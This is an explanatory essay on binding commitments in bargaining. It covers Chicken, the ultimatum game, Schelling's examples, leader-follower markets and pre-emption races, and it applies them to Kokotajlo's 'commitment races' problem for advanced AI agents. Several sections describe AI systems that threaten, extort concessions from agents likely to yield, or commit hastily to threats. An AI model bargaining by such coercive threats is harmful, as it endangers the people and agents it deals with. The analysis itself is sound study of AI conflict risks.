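# Why committing first can win a bargain between advanced agents, and when it does not

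## Binding commitments and the game of Chicken

A binding commitment removes an agent's later options, or makes them bad enough that the agent will act as it has announced. People who bargain sometimes bind themselves this way on purpose. Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes union officials who persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would fail to get close to $2 an hour. The officials then can't come back with $1.60, even if they would like to, because they might lose their positions. An employer who understands this has to choose between paying close to $2 and facing a strike. Giving up the option to settle for less may therefore get the union a higher wage.

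Such tactics are part of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Schelling had wages, tariffs and wars in mind. Some AI researchers have since asked the same questions about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves far more firmly than people can, for instance by altering their own code. Most of the argument can be followed with two small games and a few definitions.

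### Chicken

Two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. Each can hold firm by driving straight or yield by swerving. A driver who holds firm while the other yields wins, and if both hold firm they crash. Bertrand Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, compared this sport of "youthful degenerates" with brinkmanship, the Cold War policy of pushing a confrontation close to war, hoping the other side would back down. Strategists have used the game as a model of conflict ever since.

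In the table below, A picks a row and B picks a column at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff measures how much a side wants an outcome, counting everything it cares about.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A holds firm** | 4, 1 | c, c |

The crash payoff, c, is what each side gets when both hold firm. Two values are enough here, 0 for a crash that is merely the worst outcome in the table and −10 for a disaster. The game is Chicken because winning beats a draw, a draw beats giving way alone, and giving way alone beats the crash. If c were 2, holding firm would give a higher payoff whatever the other side did, and the game would become the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which neither side has a selfish reason to yield.

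A *best response* is the choice that gives a side the highest payoff, given what the other side does. If B yields, A's best response is to hold firm, since 4 is more than 3. If B holds firm, A's best response is to yield, since 1 is more than c. The same is true for B, so each side wants to do the opposite of the other.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which each side's choice is a best response to the other's. Both drivers yielding is not an equilibrium, because either could get 4 instead of 3 by holding firm. Both holding firm is not one either, because either could get 1 instead of c by yielding. The two outcomes in which one driver holds firm and the other yields are both equilibria. If A holds firm and B yields, A can't do better than 4, and B would drop from 1 to c by holding firm too. Game theorists call these equilibria *pure* because neither side chooses at random.

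There is a third equilibrium, in which both sides do leave it to chance. Suppose B holds firm with probability p. Then A can expect:

- from holding firm, pc + 4(1 − p)
- from yielding, p + 3(1 − p), which comes to 3 − 2p

A is willing to randomise only if these two amounts are equal; otherwise A would simply take the better one. Setting them equal gives

p = 1/(2 − c).

If both sides hold firm with this probability, neither can gain by doing anything else, and the pair of gambles is a *mixed* equilibrium.

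| | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each side holds firm with probability | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Both hold firm and crash | 1 play in 4 | 1 play in 144 |
| Expected payoff to each side | 2 | about 2.83 |

Oddly, both drivers do better on average when the crash is worse. When c is −10, they hold firm so rarely that in about 84% of plays both swerve and each get 3. When c is 0, the gamble leaves both worse off than tossing a coin beforehand to decide who has to swerve, which would give each of them 2.5 on average.

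### Why the payoffs don't settle who yields

Roger Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for taking Nash equilibrium seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so they could not all keep believing it. This argument is powerful when a game has only one equilibrium, but Chicken has three. The argument rules out the prediction that both players will yield, but it still allows the predictions that only A will yield, that only B will yield, or that each will randomize between yielding and holding firm.

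The payoffs give no grounds for favouring A over B, since the two players are interchangeable. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked for years on a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. In this game, such a rule could at most recommend the equilibrium in which both players gamble and sometimes crash.

So something outside the payoff table has to break the tie. Myerson gives an example very close to Chicken, in which two people can each claim a nearby asset or leave it alone. The asset is worth 99, and a fight over it costs each of them 1. If both expect the first person to claim it and the second to defer, neither has a reason to do otherwise. Myerson suggests that ownership amounts to this shared expectation. Without it, in the mixed equilibrium, each person claims the asset 99 times in 100, so they fight nearly every time and gain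 nothing on average.

A custom about ownership works as a focal point. Schelling's idea was that anything in the players' history or surroundings can draw their attention to one equilibrium and lead them to expect it. A commitment can also select an equilibrium, but one side makes it deliberately and in its own favour. A driver who visibly can't swerve leaves the other a choice between payoffs of 1 and c, which is why the first to commit wins.

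### The ultimatum game

In Chicken the two sides choose at the same moment, while in the ultimatum game they take turns. One player, the proposer, has $10 to divide and offers the other, the responder, some whole number of dollars. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she rejects, both get nothing, and there is no second round.

*Backward induction* means starting from the last decision and working back to the first. Suppose that both players care only about their own money, which is a large assumption. The responder decides last. Facing an offer of $1, she compares $1 with nothing and accepts, and she would accept anything larger for the same reason. The proposer can work this out in advance, so he offers $1 and keeps $9. (An offer of $0 leaves her indifferent, so he might even get away with that.)

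This answer is not the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder plans to reject anything below $5, and the proposer expects this and offers $5. He can't gain by offering less, because she would reject it, or by offering more, because he would keep less. She can't gain by turning down $5. Each is playing a best response to the other, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning would support a split that gives the responder $9.

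But if the proposer did offer $4, she would abandon her plan and accept, because $4 is better than nothing. *Subgame perfection* excludes equilibria of this sort. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some point onward, when the players know everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' plans are best responses to each other in every subgame, including the ones that play never reaches. The plan to reject $4 is not a best response in the subgame that begins with an offer of $4.

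The proposer has the advantage because the rules forbid a second offer, which makes his first one binding without any effort on his part. Schelling imagined a culture in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, any bargainer could put himself in the proposer's position by being the first to name a price and add those words. The responder could also gain the advantage by committing first. If, before he made his offer, she could bind herself to reject anything under $9, and he knew it, he would offer $9.

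### Plans, bluffs, threats and promises

The responder's rule about $5 is so far only a plan, which she is free to drop and will drop when keeping it costs her money. To turn it into a commitment, she has to change her own options. Schelling illustrates this with the sale of a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer, as the seller knows. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but merely insisting on that price gives the seller little reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so his best response is to refuse. If the seller would still rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, the seller does best to accept that price.

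The bet works only if the seller has good reason to believe it will stand (*credibility*) and learns of it before settling on a price (*observability*).

A buyer who claims to have made such a bet when he hasn't is *bluffing*. His options haven't changed, and he will pay more if the seller refuses to budge. Schelling also noticed a less clear case, in which the buyer has made no bet but declares himself firmly resolved not to go above $16,000, and the seller gives in. It is hard to say whether the buyer fooled the seller, because the buyer himself may not have known what he would have done if the seller had refused. Real bargainers are often in this position, somewhere between a plan and a commitment.

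Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in an analysis of the Cuban missile crisis, define a *threat* as a response rule that would hurt both sides if carried out, such as "If you offer me less than $5, I will reject it." A firm that announces it will cut its price if a competitor does, when it would do so anyway, is only informing the competitor of its incentives. A real threatener would rather not carry out the threat, both beforehand and when the time comes, so it needs a commitment to be believed. If the threat works, the threatener avoids the harm of carrying it out. A binding threat is a *conditional* commitment because the threatener's action depends on what the other side does, unlike the commitment that wins at Chicken, where a driver who can't swerve will go straight whatever the other driver does.

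A *promise* is a commitment made to the other party, who can usually release the promiser from it. A final offer could not work this way, because the opponent would cancel it at once. Bargainers need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. "Let's both swerve" is such an agreement, because each driver could raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by breaking it. Both drivers must be bound, since if only one were bound to swerve, the other would hold firm. Schelling points out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because the possibility of a suit allows them to borrow money and sign contracts. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding.

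Some demands need both a threat and a promise. A blackmailer who threatens to publish a secret must also convince the victim that he will keep quiet once he has the money, or the victim has no reason to pay.

### Where the idea came from

Schelling wrote in a 1956 essay that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding text of game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in Europe and Washington working on the Marshall Plan and on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work, and he wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson credits with changing the direction of game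 theory. Most theorists of the 1950s used models that listed what each group of players could secure by cooperating but left out who moves when and who knows what. Selten remarked in 1964 that this approach had assumed the problem of commitment away, and he went on to develop subgame perfection.

The 1956 essay already describes a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that his opponent, realising this, has to yield. The more famous driver, who throws his steering wheel out of the window, seems to date from the 1960s. Writers usually credit the image to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) likened escalation to Chicken, as The New York Review of Books noted in its review, though an earlier printed version may well exist. Kahn called the wider family of tactics the "rationality of irrationality", a phrase that Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*,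 traces to the same book. The steering wheel also appears in *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that gave the AI version of the problem its name. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing before the other, and so commits earlier than it otherwise would. The post originally dated discussion of the problem to "at least 2016", and a later edit moved the date back to 2009. Kokotajlo calls the agents in such a race "consequentialists", in the narrow sense that they look only at the expected results of their actions and don't care whether somebody's earlier bad behaviour produced the choice in front of them. A plainer name is *best responders*, since such an agent takes the other side's commitment as given and does whatever is then best for itself.

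## Why the first visible commitment wins

A best responder gives way to an opponent who has already committed, provided that a few other conditions hold. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The first mover cannot undo its commitment.
2. The responder learns of the commitment before choosing.
3. The responder is still free to choose.
4. The responder is a best responder.
5. Yielding is better for the responder than a crash.

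Therefore the responder yields.

In Chicken, if A throws away the steering wheel and B sees it happen, B can only swerve and get 1 or crash and get c. As long as c is below 1, B swerves and A gets 4. The value of c still affects how much A gains and B loses compared with the mixed equilibrium, where each driver expects 2 if c is 0 and about 2.83 if c is −10. By committing first, A gains 2 in the first case and about 1.17 in the second, while B loses 1 and about 1.83 respectively.

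The same premises hold in the ultimatum game, where the rules make the offer binding and the proposer keeps $9 of the $10 (or $9.99 if offers can be in cents).

A bargainer can win by committing first without being stronger, richer or cleverer than the other side. Schelling thought that such qualities could even be a handicap. He wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling described commitment with a phrase from accident law. When two people are heading for a collision, one may lose the power to prevent it before the other does, and the one who can still prevent it has the "last clear chance". A bargainer who commits leaves that chance to the other side and makes sure the other side knows it.

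### What happens when a premise fails

Suppose A keeps a spare steering wheel under the seat and B knows it. If B drives straight, A's best response is to fit the spare and swerve. So B drives straight and A ends up with 1, having gained nothing by throwing away the first wheel.

Throwing the wheel away is worse for A on a dark road, where B can't see it. B chooses as if nothing had happened, but A can no longer swerve. If B randomizes as in the mixed equilibrium, A's expected payoff is 2 or about 2.83, the same as if A had kept the wheel. If B nearly always holds firm, they will probably crash.

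B may also see the commitment but be unable to yield, because B's own wheel is gone. Then both get c. People sometimes put themselves in B's position to protect themselves from threats. Schelling's example is a police officer who writes the licence number on a numbered ticket, in ink that he can't erase, before he speaks to the driver. The officer has nothing left to concede, so the driver has no reason to threaten him. But this only helps if the driver knows about it in time. If the driver has already bound himself to carry out a threat, they both suffer.

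An agent that refuses to yield out of spite can still be a best responder. Schelling's house buyer, who bets that he won't pay more than $16,000, gets his price unless the seller is "enraged and withholds the house in sheer spite". Payoffs are supposed to include everything a person cares about, so if the seller would rather lose the sale than give in, refusing is his best response. His case violates a different assumption, that yielding is better for him than a crash. The premise about best responders fails when an agent refuses even though, at that moment and by its own standards, yielding would be better, as it might if it follows a policy of never giving in to such demands.

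Finally, the first mover can ask for too much. Suppose the seller has another offer of $17,000 that the buyer doesn't know about. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so any price between the two would suit them both, but his bet rules them all out. Schelling listed this among the dangers common to all such tactics, along with the difficulty of knowing how strong a commitment is.

A small calculation shows how much of this a first mover can tolerate. Suppose that A has committed irrevocably, and that with probability r B drives straight anyway, because B didn't see, couldn't swerve or wouldn't. A can then expect

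4(1 − r) + cr.

This is better than the mixed equilibrium only if r is less than 1/(2 − c), the probability that B drives straight in that equilibrium. So when c is 0, committing is worthwhile for A even if B drives straight almost half the time. When c is −10, it is worthwhile only if B does so less than one time in 12. A worse crash gives B more reason to swerve, but A can also tolerate much less risk that B drives straight.

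### The culture of "cross my heart"

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. Anybody there can commit just by saying them, and everybody who hears them believes them. This custom removes most of these problems, and the one that remains is the order in which people speak.

In the house example, the buyer would pay up to $20,000, the seller would go a little below $16,000 if he had to, and we can suppose each knows the other's limit. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. For Schelling, the basic difficulty of haggling is that at any such price, at least one of them would concede more rather than lose the sale, and the other knows it. Each concedes only when he thinks the other won't, and the other's choice depends in turn on what he expects the first to do, so nothing in the situation determines where they stop.

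The words "cross my heart" end the bargaining by binding the speaker to a price. If the buyer first says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only sell at that price or keep the house, so he sells. If the seller commits first to $19,000, the buyer pays $19,000. Speaking a moment sooner is worth $3,000 to either of them, although neither has a better case or more power to hurt the other.

Schelling then supposed that only part of the population belongs to the cult. If a seller who doesn't belong speaks first and says "$19,000", that is only an opening bid, because everyone knows he can go back on it. A buyer who does belong can still answer with a final offer of $16,000. So the advantage goes to the first person to commit, who may not be the first to speak. In another variation, neither side knows the other's limit. They have to probe and mislead each other for a while before either can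 safely make a final offer, since a demand beyond the other's limit would end in no sale. The pure version of the story leaves out this risk of committing too early.

### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem*. He writes that best responders are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards", because they adapt to whatever incentives other agents have set up. They give in to a threat if it is credible and nothing else is at stake.

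When two such agents meet, each has both a motive to threaten and a disposition to submit, so the order of their commitments determines which one does which. The agent that commits first can steer the one that commits later. Kokotajlo applies this to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken, extracting concessions under threat, and dividing a pie. If the victim is also a best responder, it is protected only if it has already committed to not giving in. By "first" he means that the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice, even if the commitment wasn't made earlier in time.

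Economists have long known from the ultimatum game that an agent concerned only with its own payoff will accept a low offer, because refusing would leave it with nothing. Kokotajlo adds that one agent's willingness to give in makes bullying work for the other, and that the same agent can play either part. An AI system built only to get good results in each situation it meets might behave this way even if nobody intended it to threaten or submit.

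Bargainers usually meet again, and someone who gives in today can expect a larger demand tomorrow, so even a selfish agent has a reason to resist. Kokotajlo accepts this for ordinary cases. A best responder won't hand over its lunch money to a school bully if it expects that to invite more bullying. But he thinks the stakes can be high enough, or the effects on reputation weak enough, for the first mover to win anyway, and he cites the folk theorem in support.

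The folk theorem is a family of results about games repeated by the same players. Roughly, players who care enough about the future can keep up almost any pattern of play that gives each of them a better payoff than the worst the others could force on them, because anyone who departs from the pattern can expect punishment. In repeated Chicken, A can drive straight and B can swerve in every round. If both expect this to continue, neither gains by changing.

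But the two drivers could also keep up a fair arrangement. Suppose that both swerve in every round, and both understand that if one drives straight, the other will drive straight in every later round. A driver who cheats gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each later round (1 instead of 3). Neither will cheat as long as each round matters to them at least a third as much as the round before it. The theorem therefore supports equal treatment as much as it supports an advantage for the first mover. Repetition gives the players more equilibria to choose from, but something else must determine which one they choose.

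A reader asked Kokotajlo in the comments under the post how the folk theorem showed that the first mover wins. He replied that he hadn't meant to suggest that it proved anything, and offered an intuition instead. If both players start out believing that A will punish B forever for departing from the arrangement A prefers, A will get that arrangement, and a credible early commitment is one way for A to create that belief. That seems right, but it is a claim about where expectations come from, and the theorem takes expectations as given.

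How well the advantage survives repetition depends a good deal on how long the commitment lasts. Suppose A binds itself for only one round at a time, and B considers refusing once to teach A a lesson. Refusing lowers B's payoff in that round by 1 if c is 0 and by 11 if c is −10. If it persuades A to settle for both swerving, B gains 2 in every later round. One later round more than makes up for the milder crash, but making up for the disastrous one takes six, which fits Kokotajlo's remark about high stakes. If A has bound itself for all future rounds at the start, refusing can't change what A does, so repetition doesn't help B.

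### What a threat can extract

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that the harm you can threaten limits the concessions you can get. If the worst you can do to me would lower my payoff by X, you can get me to accept outcomes that are up to X worse for me, but no worse, because past that point I would rather take the punishment.

In Chicken, the crash payoff, c, sets this limit. B will swerve for a payoff of 1, but would also swerve for 0.5, or for −9 if the crash payoff is −10. So an opponent who could attach further conditions to yielding, such as making B hand over the car afterwards, could push B's payoff down almost to c. In the ultimatum game, the worst the proposer can do is leave the responder with no money, and an offer of $1 is already close to that.

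The commenter concluded that commitment races matter less than Kokotajlo supposed. In the commenter's view, an agent much stronger than its rivals has little use for what it could extort from them, and a weak one can't threaten much. Threats would therefore matter only between agents of similar strength, or where destroying things is far easier than creating them, and the commenter expected neither to be common. Kokotajlo agreed that power is useful but replied that agents able to commit would still be under pressure to do so early.

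X does limit what the victim loses, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the threatener may gain far more than that. A night watchman loses little by handing over a key, and the thief might gain a fortune. Schelling suggested that employers who rotate their watchmen, or assign them in random pairs, protect them from threats as well as from bribes. He also noticed that a threat needn't hurt the victim more than it hurts the person making it. The owner of a new car can threaten to smash it into an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it.

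Destruction was usually much easier than creation in the nuclear confrontations around which this theory developed. Schelling saw no upper limit to the size of a useful deterrent threat, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. He made an exception for threats so large that nobody believes them.

### Games in which it is better to wait

A best responder does what is best for itself, which may not be good for the first mover. In *matching pennies*, two players each put down a penny. A wins B's penny if both show the same side, and otherwise B wins A's. If A irrevocably commits to heads and B sees this before choosing, B's best response is tails. A then loses every round, whereas choosing at random in secret would have broken even on average.

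A can avoid the loss by committing to a gamble, for instance to toss the coin and keep it covered until B has chosen. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) studies this more generally, comparing two-player games in which both sides choose at once with versions in which one side, the leader, commits first and the other gives a best response. Setting aside complications that arise when payoffs tie, a leader who can commit to a gamble as well as to a definite move does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. The leader also does at least as well as in any *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players follow a shared signal, like the drivers who toss a coin beforehand to decide who has to swerve.

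Chicken is an easy case of this result because the leader gets 4, its highest payoff in the table. The commitment also brings about an outcome that was already an equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in games with a finite list of options and no awkward ties, whenever the best thing to commit to is a definite move, that move and the best response to it form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The commitment then selects the equilibrium that is best for the leader.

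Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The followers then respond to each other as well as to the leader. This matters for AI because a world with many advanced systems would contain a lot of bargains with more than two sides.

Even with two players, the guarantee only compares leading with choosing at the same time. Following may be better still, and often is when firms compete on price. van Damme and Hurkens (2001), in *Endogenous Price Leadership*, studied two firms that sell similar but not identical products. A simplified version of their model has two identical shops with no costs. Each sells 100 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price, plus one for every dollar of its rival's price. If the rival charges q, a shop earns most by charging (100 + q)/2. When both choose at once, each therefore charges $100. If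 one shop posts its price first, it can work out how the other will respond, and it does best to post $150. The other then undercuts it by charging $125.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop, if both post at once | $100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| The shop that posts first | $150 | 75 | $11,250 |
| The shop that posts second | $125 | 125 | $15,625 |

Posting first is better than posting together, as the general result requires. Posting second is better still, because the leader's high price lets the follower charge less and still earn more. (In van Damme and Hurkens's model, a rival's price affects a shop's sales less than its own price does, which changes the amounts but not their order.) The earlier papers they cite for this include Esther Gal-Or's *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985).

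Both shops would like to wait, but if both do, they end up posting together and earn only $10,000 each. Suppose each can either post $150 now or wait to see what the other does. A shop's outcomes, from best to worst, are to wait while the other posts ($15,625), for both to post ($15,000), to post while the other waits ($11,250), and for both to wait ($10,000). That is the same order as 4, 3, 1 and c, with waiting in the role of holding firm. The shops are playing Chicken over who has to go first, and a shop that could visibly bind itself to wait would win. Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm would give way if neither could bind itself and their costs differed. Using Harsanyi and Selten's measure of risk, they concluded that the firm with lower costs would post first, because waiting was the riskier choice for it.

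By contrast, two firms that choose how much to produce may each want to lead. Suppose the market price is $12 minus the total number of units they make, again with no costs. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns $16. If one commits first, it makes 6, the other cuts back to 3, and they earn $18 and $9. Van Damme and Hurkens call the struggle to lead that may follow a "Stackelberg war", after the economist who studied these roles in the 1930s.

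The two markets illustrate a more general result. Von Stengel (2010) showed in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* that, in markets with two identical firms and under some technical conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would if both firms had chosen at the same time. So either both firms want to go first or both want to go second.

Leading can also be a disadvantage when firms compete on quantity and the leader knows something the follower doesn't. In *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, Gal-Or (1987) considered firms with private information about demand. The follower can learn from the leader's output how strong demand is, so the leader produces less than it otherwise would to make demand look weak. The follower can nearly always see through this, and over a wide range of cases it ends up better off than the leader.

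### Which bargains are like Chicken

Schelling gives the example of two trucks carrying dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for only one. Both drivers would rather back up than collide, but each would rather the other backed up. If one can't reverse, the other's best response is to back up. A bargain is a game of Chicken when both sides prefer some outcomes to a breakdown, they disagree about which of those outcomes it should be, and firmness on one side makes yielding the best response on the other.

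Matching pennies lacks the first feature, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The second is missing when two drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use, because a commitment by either one would help both and neither minds who makes it. The third is missing when the two shops set prices, because the best response to a high price is a slightly lower one that takes some of the leader's customers.

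Many wage disputes, house sales and military standoffs have all three features, at least as long as the demand stays within what the other side can accept. So the first mover needs to know roughly where that limit is. An agent that commits before finding this out may win less than it could have, or demand too much and end up in the crash.

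## Why both sides hurry, and what happens when both commit

In the argument so far, one side happened to move first. If either side could move first, both have a reason to compete for that position, and both may try to take it if they see the advantage.

### Choosing when to move

The economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky (1990) made timing part of the game by letting each of two firms choose which of two periods to act in, and they compared two sets of rules. In the earlier example of firms that choose quantities, each earns $16 if they choose at the same time, while a leader earns $18 and a follower $9.

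Suppose each firm first announces when it will produce, and picks a quantity only once it knows the order. A firm that announces the early period earns $18 if its rival announces the late one and $16 if its rival also announces the early one. A firm that announces the late period earns $16 if its rival also announces the late one and $9 if its rival announces the early one. Early is better whatever the rival does, so both firms announce early, produce at the same time and earn $16 each, the same as if they had no choice of timing. Chicken works the same way under these rules. Both drivers hurry to be early and then play the ordinary game. Hurrying leaves them no worse off, because announcing "early" doesn't commit a driver to going straight.

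Under Hamilton and Slutsky's other rules, a firm that acts early must fix its quantity without knowing whether its rival is doing the same, which is closer to throwing away a steering wheel. A firm that waits sees what its rival did. If both firms try to lead by making 6 units, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing. From best to worst, a firm's outcomes are now leading alone ($18), both firms waiting ($16), following ($9) and both firms leading ($0). Payoffs in Chicken have the same order, with leading equivalent to holding firm.

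There are three equilibria in which neither firm chooses at random. Either firm can lead while the other follows, or both can each commit early to making 4 units. The last is fragile, because a firm never earns less by waiting than by committing to 4 units, and sometimes earns more. So the theory predicts one leader and one follower, but not which firm will lead.

People in laboratory experiments don't hurry as much as these models predict. In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) tested the rules with announcements and found that a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second period, although the first is always better for a player who cares only about profit. *To commit or not to commit* tested the rules under which an early firm chooses blind. Outcomes with one leader and one follower were extremely rare. Players often produced the quantities they would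 have produced by choosing at the same time, and sometimes they colluded.

### Racing the gain away

With more than two dates to choose from, each side can try to commit just before the other. Economists call this a *pre-emption game*, and a standard example is deciding when to adopt a new technology that becomes cheaper over time.

Suppose a machine costs $160,000 to install today, and the cost falls by $10,000 a year until it settles at $40,000 in year 12. The first firm to install it earns $100,000 before subtracting that cost, and the second firm eventually makes a profit of $20,000. For simplicity, a dollar in year 12 counts the same as a dollar today. A firm with no rival would wait until year 12 and make a profit of $60,000.

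But if its rival plans to wait until year 12, a firm can install just before then, clear nearly $60,000 and leave the rival with $20,000. The rival expects this and would rather install slightly earlier still. The same reasoning pushes the date back to year 8, when the machine costs $80,000 and the first firm clears $20,000, the same as the second. Before year 8, a firm does better by coming second. Installing in year 8 instead of just before year 12 costs the first firm about $40,000, and the second firm gains nothing from it.

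Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, proved a general version of this for two firms. The threat of pre-emption removes the advantage of being first by leaving both with the same profit. This does not hold in general for more than two firms. The paper also shows that the two firms need not race. If a firm would gain little enough by pre-empting its rival, there is an equilibrium in which both wait and adopt the technology together at a late date. This is the best outcome for them that treats both alike.

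Bargainers who wait mostly gain knowledge, such as how much the other side can accept. A race to commit loses them that benefit, just as the two firms' race loses them the savings on the machine. But the firms in this example are protected from colliding because each sees whether the other has moved, so haste only loses them money.

### Hurrying in self-defence

A bargainer that doesn't want to exploit anybody may still be in a hurry to commit. As Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent that simply makes its best response to what others do is safe from threats only if it has already visibly committed to not giving in. It therefore has to commit before the other side commits to a threat, and it usually can't tell how long it has.

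In Chicken, even a driver who only wants what the ordinary game offers has something to lose by being slow. And the obvious protection, making it impossible to swerve, is the same act as the attack. The other driver can't see the motive behind it and has to swerve or crash either way. (A commitment that resisted only bullies would be different, and needs conditions of the kind discussed later.)

Kokotajlo compares the result with the *centipede game*. In one version, there are two piles of money on a table, $4 and $1, and A and B take turns, two each. On each turn, a player can either end the game by taking the larger pile and leaving the other player the smaller one, or pass, which doubles both piles. If both players pass every time, A gets $64 and B gets $16.

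At the last turn the piles hold $32 and $8, and B gets more by taking $32 than by passing and receiving $16. A can foresee this on the turn before, and gets more by taking $16 than by passing and being left with $8. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so A takes $4 on the first turn and B gets $1. If they had reached the last turn, A would have received $8 and B $32.

In Kokotajlo's version, passing means taking more time to learn about the world and each other before committing to anything. Agents would be better off if they all did this, but each gains by committing earlier, while it still knows little. He accepts that they will also have a motive to think longer before doing anything drastic, but he claims that the pressure to influence others will make them commit much sooner than they otherwise should.

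The comparison captures the temptation well, but cooperation in the centipede game breaks down because players reason back from a last turn they both know about. Agents who might meet at some unknown time have no such turn. Also, only one player in the centipede game can take the money at a time, whereas two agents that commit without seeing each other's choices can both end up with nothing, or with something much worse.

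### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling described how this happens by adding a postal service to his culture of "cross my heart". The buyer and seller of the house now bargain by letter. Those words bind the writer as soon as the letter is signed, but the other person learns of them only when it arrives.

Suppose the buyer signs an offer of $16,000 on Monday, and on Tuesday, before it arrives, the seller signs a demand for $19,000. Each is now bound to a price that the other can no longer accept, so there is no sale, although either price would have suited them both. Signing a day earlier doesn't help the buyer, because he could have won only if the seller had read his offer before signing the demand.

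Each writer therefore has to consider that the other may already have signed, or may sign before the letter arrives. Schelling noticed that this can favour someone who can't be reached, as long as the other side knows this. If the seller is travelling and can't receive post, no letter will stop him from committing. The buyer then knows that only he can prevent a stalemate, by not committing himself.

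### To commit or to wait

To see how often both sides would commit at once, take Chicken with c = 0 and let each driver decide, before the game, whether to commit to driving straight or to wait. Neither sees the other's decision until it is too late to change their own. If only one commits, the other sees this in time to swerve. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.

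| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A commits** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This has the structure of Chicken again. In one equilibrium A commits and B waits, and in another they swap roles. If nothing tells the drivers which of these to expect, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each commits with the same probability, x. Then A can expect:

- from committing, 4(1 − x)
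- from waiting, x + 2(1 − x), which comes to 2 − x

These are equal when x = 2/3. Each driver then commits two times in three, both commit in 4/9 of cases, and each expects a payoff of 4/3. Each would have expected 2 without the option to commit, so the option makes both of them worse off.

The same calculation for c = −10 gives a milder result.

| | c = 0 | c = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Each driver commits with probability | 2/3 | about 0.10 |
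| Both commit | 4 times in 9 | about once in 109 |
| Chance of a crash, including those after both wait | 47% | 1.5% |
| Chance of a crash if nobody could commit | 25% | 0.7% |
| Expected payoff to each | 1.33 | about 2.66 |
| Expected payoff if nobody could commit | 2 | about 2.83 |

In both columns the chance of a crash roughly doubles. A worse crash makes the drivers more careful, but not enough to recover what they had before.

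More chances to commit leave both drivers worse off. Suppose that if both wait, they see this and get one more chance before the game begins. With c = 0, that last chance is worth only 4/3 to each, so they gain less by both waiting at the first. Each now commits at the first chance with probability 8/11 instead of 2/3, and expects about 1.09. With three chances, each expects about 1.02. The figure keeps falling towards 1, the payoff from letting the other driver win. As with the two firms and the machine, the race uses up nearly all the gain from being first.

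Kokotajlo considers the objection that any AI system foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other bad arguments for acting hastily, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The calculation gives a reason for his caution, because the drivers in it aren't making a mistake. Each knows the payoffs and the odds, and still can't do better by waiting more often.

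One driver also wouldn't gain by giving up the option to commit while the other kept it. If A visibly can't commit, B commits and A gets 1, which is less than 4/3. Both drivers would gain if they could give up the option together. Schelling mentions negotiators who might do this. A politician can bind himself by stating a demand in public, where any retreat would embarrass him, so two sides that fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret.

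Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, built a similar step into a formal model. Their players can make a series of small, costly commitments before a game, and can also commit to making no further ones. When the players' interests coincide, as when two people simply need to meet in the better of two places, the model's only equilibrium is the good outcome, and nobody has to make a commitment to reach it. They point out that this result doesn't hold for games in general. In Chicken, for example, a driver who promises never to commit invites the other to commit.

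### Incompatible demands

Chicken allows only two choices, but bargainers over money can choose how much to demand. Vincent Crawford (1982) was the first to examine in a formal model whether they would avoid deadlock by asking for less, and he found that they might not.

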